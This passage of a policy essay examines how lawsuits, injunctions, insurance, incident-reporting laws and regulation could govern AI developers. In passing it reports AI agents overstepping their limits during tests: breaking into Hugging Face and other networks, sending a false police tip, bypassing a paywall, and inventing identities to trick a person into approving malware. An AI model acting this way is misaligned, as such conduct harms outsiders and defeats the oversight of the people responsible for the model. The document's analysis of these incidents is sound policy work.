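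The incidents also show how hard it would be to find plaintiffs for Weil's scheme. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued OpenAI. Suppose the tests carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so that N is $100 million, and that they harmed 80 victims equally. Each victim would be entitled to $1.25 million in punitive damages. If only one sued, OpenAI would pay for little more than 1% of the risk. A court could multiply the award to account for the victims who didn't sue, but it would first have to find out how many there were.

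OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall around vote-count data in Georgia. Even if OpenAI's problems had gone unnoticed, these reports would have given the public some warning.

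### Asking a court to act before the harm

A plaintiff who seeks an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) instead of damages doesn't always have to wait for a serious injury. For example, an injunction requiring a developer to monitor its agents more closely could prevent a catastrophe that no damages award could repair.

Iowa's October 14 suit includes a separate count over agent testing and seeks the same remedies as the other states' suits. Iowa's attorney general can enforce the state's consumer fraud law even if no customer was injured. If the count rests on that law, Iowa will have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, but won't always have to prove that anyone lost money or relied on what OpenAI said. OpenAI's reported reply to the states was mainly about ChatGPT's protections for children.

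On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff can use the law only if the practice has cost it money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by ruling that staff time spent responding to a practice can count. The plaintiffs will still have to show that they had such costs apart from the lawsuit itself.

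People who sue over a harm that has not yet happened will have to persuade a judge that the danger is more than speculation. In 2008, two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm didn't entitle them to sue.

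The case against the AI companies is stronger than the collider case because the companies have described the danger themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on AI that could permanently destroy humanity. In addition, state courts don't have to follow the federal rule that ended the collider case. Using the companies' statements as evidence may, however, make executives less willing to repeat them.

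Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the five companies' formal answers were not yet due in early December. The companies will probably argue that the groups have not been injured themselves and that elected officials, not a judge, should decide how fast to develop AI. The second argument has some force against a request to halt development altogether, but much less against a request to stop agents from breaking into other people's computers, which is already illegal.

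California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that its testing was a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. Florida's Attorney General had made a public nuisance claim against OpenAI in June. Public officials can bring such a case without finding an individual victim, while a private person needs a special injury. California has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. If it does, the court can order the company to abate the nuisance by removing the danger or paying for its removal.

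The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections during tests while assuring the public that it kept the models under strict control. The state also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, and it seeks an injunction, civil penalties and abatement. That law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each loss of control in the complaint counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most about $200,000, a negligible sum for the company. Penalties for misleading the public could be much larger. In an earlier case over pelvic implants, California courts counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million.

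An OpenAI spokesperson replied that California appears to single the company out "over a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI added that it takes the problem seriously and wants strong, practical standards for the whole industry. The Anthropic incidents support the claim that other developers face this problem, but they don't show that OpenAI tested its models safely. The reply is stronger as an argument about whether a lawsuit would be effective, since an order against one developer could slow it down while its competitors carried on with similar tests.

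A nuisance case can also take as long as an injury suit. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, other California cities and counties joined the suit, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts also disagree about what nuisance law covers. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it didn't think nuisance law covered the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance, since it concerns what the company's own agents did during tests, not what customers did with something it sold.

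A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, before a full trial, but would have to decide what safe testing requires. A general order to use adequate safeguards would be hard to enforce, while a detailed order would make the judge responsible for technical rules that might be out of date within months. The most useful order might require OpenAI to let independent experts inspect its tests and to report every escape promptly.

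California's investigation has already produced some information. The state announced it in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By the time California sued, OpenAI had admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, about four times the number of cases it had published a month before. The two counts may use different definitions. California complains that OpenAI still refuses to describe all the incidents in detail, so other developers can't yet learn much from them.

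## Insurance, incident reporting and regulation as earlier signals

California did not learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents until after it opened an investigation. Insurance and incident reporting could provide earlier signals. Insurers have to price harm before it happens, and under a reporting law, a regulator can learn of an incident within days, even if nobody has grounds to sue.

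### How a premium charges for future harm

The developer in the earlier examples, whose system has a 5% chance of causing $500 million of harm, skips a $10 million precaution if payment comes six years late. The precaution would prevent $15 million of expected harm, but at a 15% discount rate it saves the developer only $6.5 million in present value.

Suppose instead that it has to insure itself fully before the release. Insurers invest their reserves while they wait to pay claims, so an insurer might discount the same payments at only 4%. Leaving aside its expenses and profit, it would lower the premium for a developer that took the precaution by

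$15 million ÷ 1.04⁶ ≈ $11.9 million

The developer takes the precaution because doing so lowers its insurance premium now. The courts are no faster, but the insurer, which is more patient than the developer, is now the one waiting for their rulings.

Insurance matters even more for a company that couldn't pay for the harm. A start-up with $50 million would save at most $1.5 million in expected losses by taking the precaution, but if it had to buy the full $500 million of cover, it would save $11.9 million, the same as a rich developer.

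This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and observe the precaution. If it can't tell whether the developer took the precaution, it will charge the same premium either way, so the developer will save nothing by spending the $10 million. Insurance would then make the developer less careful, which is the moral hazard that Helland and Tabarrok studied in pilots. The developer also has to buy the cover. A start-up that expects to lose only $2.5 million won't choose to pay a premium of almost $20 million, so the government would probably have to require it.

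Even when insurance is compulsory, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, which leave out some of the harm their customers cause. If half of harms never led to payment, the precaution would lower the premium by only $5.9 million, and the developer would skip it again.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. He expects insurers to prevent little additional harm to a company's own customers, because market pressure already gives companies a reason to be careful. He expects them to prevent much more in rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Developers racing for market share may neglect those risks, founders may be overconfident, and no company wants to pay for safety research that its competitors can use for free.

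Car insurers overcame a similar problem with shared research. A few large insurers could agree to fund crash tests and safety ratings far more easily than millions of drivers could. For AI, Trout recommends a narrow mandate that leads to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would cover a few leading developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but says it did not fund the article.)

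Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In Trout's account, sceptics like them point to insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer can also tolerate a dangerous customer as long as the premium covers the claims. Abraham and Schwarcz don't deny that insurance sometimes reduces harm. Trout cites them in support of compulsory insurance for companies that couldn't otherwise pay claims.

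The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little of policyholders and seldom checked on them. They may even have helped to finance attackers by reimbursing ransoms.

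A single AI insurer could refuse to cover a careless developer because it would have no competitors to undercut it. But if it were a mutual, the developers it was supposed to discipline would own it. They would have a reason to be strict, since they would pay for one another's accidents, but they compete far more than nuclear operators do.

### What insurers are selling

Many American insurers use standard policy language from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it began offering three optional exclusions for generative AI. The first removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover, and the second removes only personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The third removes bodily injury and property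 damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and Allen reports that state regulators approved over 80% of insurers' requests. These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no plans to use it. A Verisk vice president who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

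A developer learns very little about safety when an insurer excludes AI from coverage. A hospital with that exclusion bears the whole risk, however carefully its model was tested. It may decide not to use AI at all, but the developer can't win back the sale by making its model safer, because the insurer would exclude the safer model too.

Some specialist insurers distinguish between AI systems. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with its customer and pays if the model does worse. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires customers to meet a safety standard for AI agents, and outside testers check them every quarter. This is close to what the theory requires, but according to Allen, such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The premium for a $50 million policy would reflect no more than a tenth of a $500 million harm.

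The leading developers have more insurance, but far from enough for a disaster. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive could set money aside for claims, but each developer would be pricing its own risk unless an outside reinsurer took a share.

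In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this isn't a prediction. But the warning is consistent with the small amounts of coverage that insurers are willing to sell.

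Insurers have good reasons for caution. Past claims are a poor guide because the technology changes so quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. Three companies' models also account for more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders at once. Fire insurers can spread their risk because houses in different towns rarely burn down on the same day.

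Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers price AI cover partly on tests of how a system performs, much as a cyber insurer can have hackers probe a customer's defences. They think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and standards. For the worst disasters, they recommend special arrangements, including government backing.

American nuclear insurance offers a model for insuring AI developers. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators share the cost of a larger accident, and the government backs them. Allen describes a proposed AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The shared fund would give each developer a financial incentive to care about its competitors' safety. Government backing would weaken that incentive if developers came to rely on it.

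Abraham is more optimistic that insurers can cover AI than that they can regulate it. In May 2026, he and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because a dedicated market would develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right, but the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and did little to make its customers safer.

### Reports that need no injured plaintiff

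In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. In one run, Allen writes, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update containing hidden malware. The government testers could warn the developers and the public without waiting for a victim to sue.

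Reporting laws are meant to get similar warnings from developers. The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
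| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Signed July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Applies since August 2025 |
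| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

Many of these triggers still require somebody to get hurt. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another trigger. Deception is one, but only if it subverts the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer could reasonably argue that an attack like July's did not meet this standard.

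A lower reporting threshold would catch more near misses. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year to NASA's confidential database, most of them about events that would never lead to a lawsuit. An AI regulator with a small staff might struggle to find the important reports among so many, but a fault that several developers had reported would stand out.

Reporting deadlines also don't help when the developer hasn't noticed an incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim.

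Other developers may learn of a failure even later, because California keeps the reports confidential and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. A regulator could hear of a failure within two weeks, while competitors waited up to a year for a summary that might omit the technical details they needed. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about four major models in that year. No authority seems to have published how many reports it has received under any of these laws, so it is too early to say whether the laws change what developers do.

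### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. Liability works better when companies understand the risk better than the government does, and regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would often escape being sued. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because lawsuits use up money mainly after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

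| | Chatbot injures a user | Agent breaks into a network | Attack or accident kills thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Mainly the developer | The developer, if it is watching | Developers know the model; governments know more about weapons and threats |
| Who can pay? | Large developers, but not every start-up | Large developers, unless the damage spreads widely | Probably nobody |
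| Who escapes suit? | Many, because causation is hard to prove | Many, because attacks are hard to trace | A developer whose part stays hidden, or any developer if the courts collapse |
| What does each cost to run? | Lawsuits are expensive, but so is checking thousands of apps | Checking a few leading developers is fairly cheap | Checking is cheap compared with the harm |
| Better starting point | Liability, with some basic rules | Rules on testing, with liability for damage | Regulation |

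The case for liability is strongest for chatbot injuries. A regulator couldn't write a rule for every conversation, while a developer can study its own records and a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. The main weakness of liability is that a developer may never be sued for the harm it causes. Basic rules about age checks and responses to suicidal users would also protect people who never sue.

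After the July attack, Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power to defend the wider community. OpenAI had not agreed by early September, according to Allen.

A contract can reduce what a victim is able to recover. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, a customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty agent could recover at most $200,000. The limit doesn't bind people outside the contract, but they may have trouble identifying the model that harmed them.

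Regulators can reduce the risk of intrusions without understanding a model perfectly, by requiring developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and have someone watch them. A rule that specified the software would soon be out of date, so it makes sense to set the required result and let developers choose the method.

The choice is clearest for a mass-casualty event because probably no company could pay for the damage, even though neither companies nor governments can estimate the event's probability well. Lawsuits over near misses might still add some deterrence, but they can't be the main protection against a disaster that may come without warning.

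Shavell's tests allow regulation and liability to be used together, and he argued that they should be. Rules would set a minimum, and liability would encourage companies to do more where a rule falls short. He also thought that obeying the rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from being sued, because a company with that protection would have no reason to deal with dangers the regulator had missed.

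### How far the two sides disagree

Weil relies mainly on liability because developers know more than regulators. For harms too large for a developer to pay for, he proposes compulsory insurance and damages for near misses. The small size of today's policies is a problem for this proposal, because a law requiring a developer to buy $20 billion of cover can't make an insurer sell it. Weil would also accept approval before release as a backstop.

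Ramakrishnan would keep negligence suits but considers regulation necessary, partly because liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. A reporting law addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to tell the government about qualifying incidents, even if the reports could hurt them in court. But developers could still avoid looking for incidents, so Ramakrishnan's argument also supports mandatory testing.

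Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore agree on much of what the law should eventually contain, and disagree mainly about which part can be most effective. The evidence so far favors Weil's view for chatbot injuries and Ramakrishnan's for catastrophes.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to giving liability a large role. Courts make tort law case by case and after the fact, so the developer of a model with countless uses can't easily predict what it will have to pay for. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

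Some states are trying versions of this idea. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027, and passing verification will give a system's developer an evidentiary advantage in a lawsuit. An Ohio bill would go further, Allen reports, by having courts presume that the developer of a verified system wasn't liable for the risks the verifier had checked, unless the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct such as concealment.

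Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as sellers of risky securities shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license verifiers and that their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, funded his research.) Those safeguards would limit corruption, but a verifier that refused to approve a large developer could still lose its best customer. Ohio's presumption therefore seems too generous, while Connecticut's approach gives courts more room to correct a bad verification.

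Others fear that regulation will protect large companies from competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives who call for regulation stand to profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers. Many compliance costs are similar for companies of any size. A $5 million safety audit would equal half of a start-up's $10 million annual revenue, but only 0.05% of a larger company's $10 billion.

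This is a strong objection to licensing every AI company, but a weak one to rules that apply only to the largest developers. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Relying on liability instead wouldn't remove the problem, because lawsuits and insurance also cost small companies proportionately more, as the Texas oil producers found.

Anthropic told California's governor that government officials should be able to ask a court to block risky models, according to *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). Officials could use this power before a model is released. A judge would have to decide which risks justify stopping a release, so the power would work much better with a clear legal standard and access to the developer's tests.

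### Federal limits on state law

Most of the American rules in this debate come from the states, and the federal government has tried several times to limit them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the reporting duties remain unless a court or Congress removes them.

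The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress from opposite parties released in June 2026, would require developers that have leading models and more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy them.

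Allen thinks the duties in Illinois and New York are close to that line. Injury suits look safer, because negligence law applies to everyone and doesn't specifically regulate AI. But developers could argue that a claim about how they trained a model amounts to regulating its development, and a court would have to decide.

A separate Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, as long as the developers publish technical information about those systems. That information could help a doctor avoid mistakes, but a patient injured by a hidden fault in the model might be able to sue only the doctor.

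The draft gives developers a year to hire their first verifier. If Congress cancelled the states' reporting duties before the federal ones took effect, regulators would have to learn of new incidents from victims, journalists and subpoenas in the meantime.
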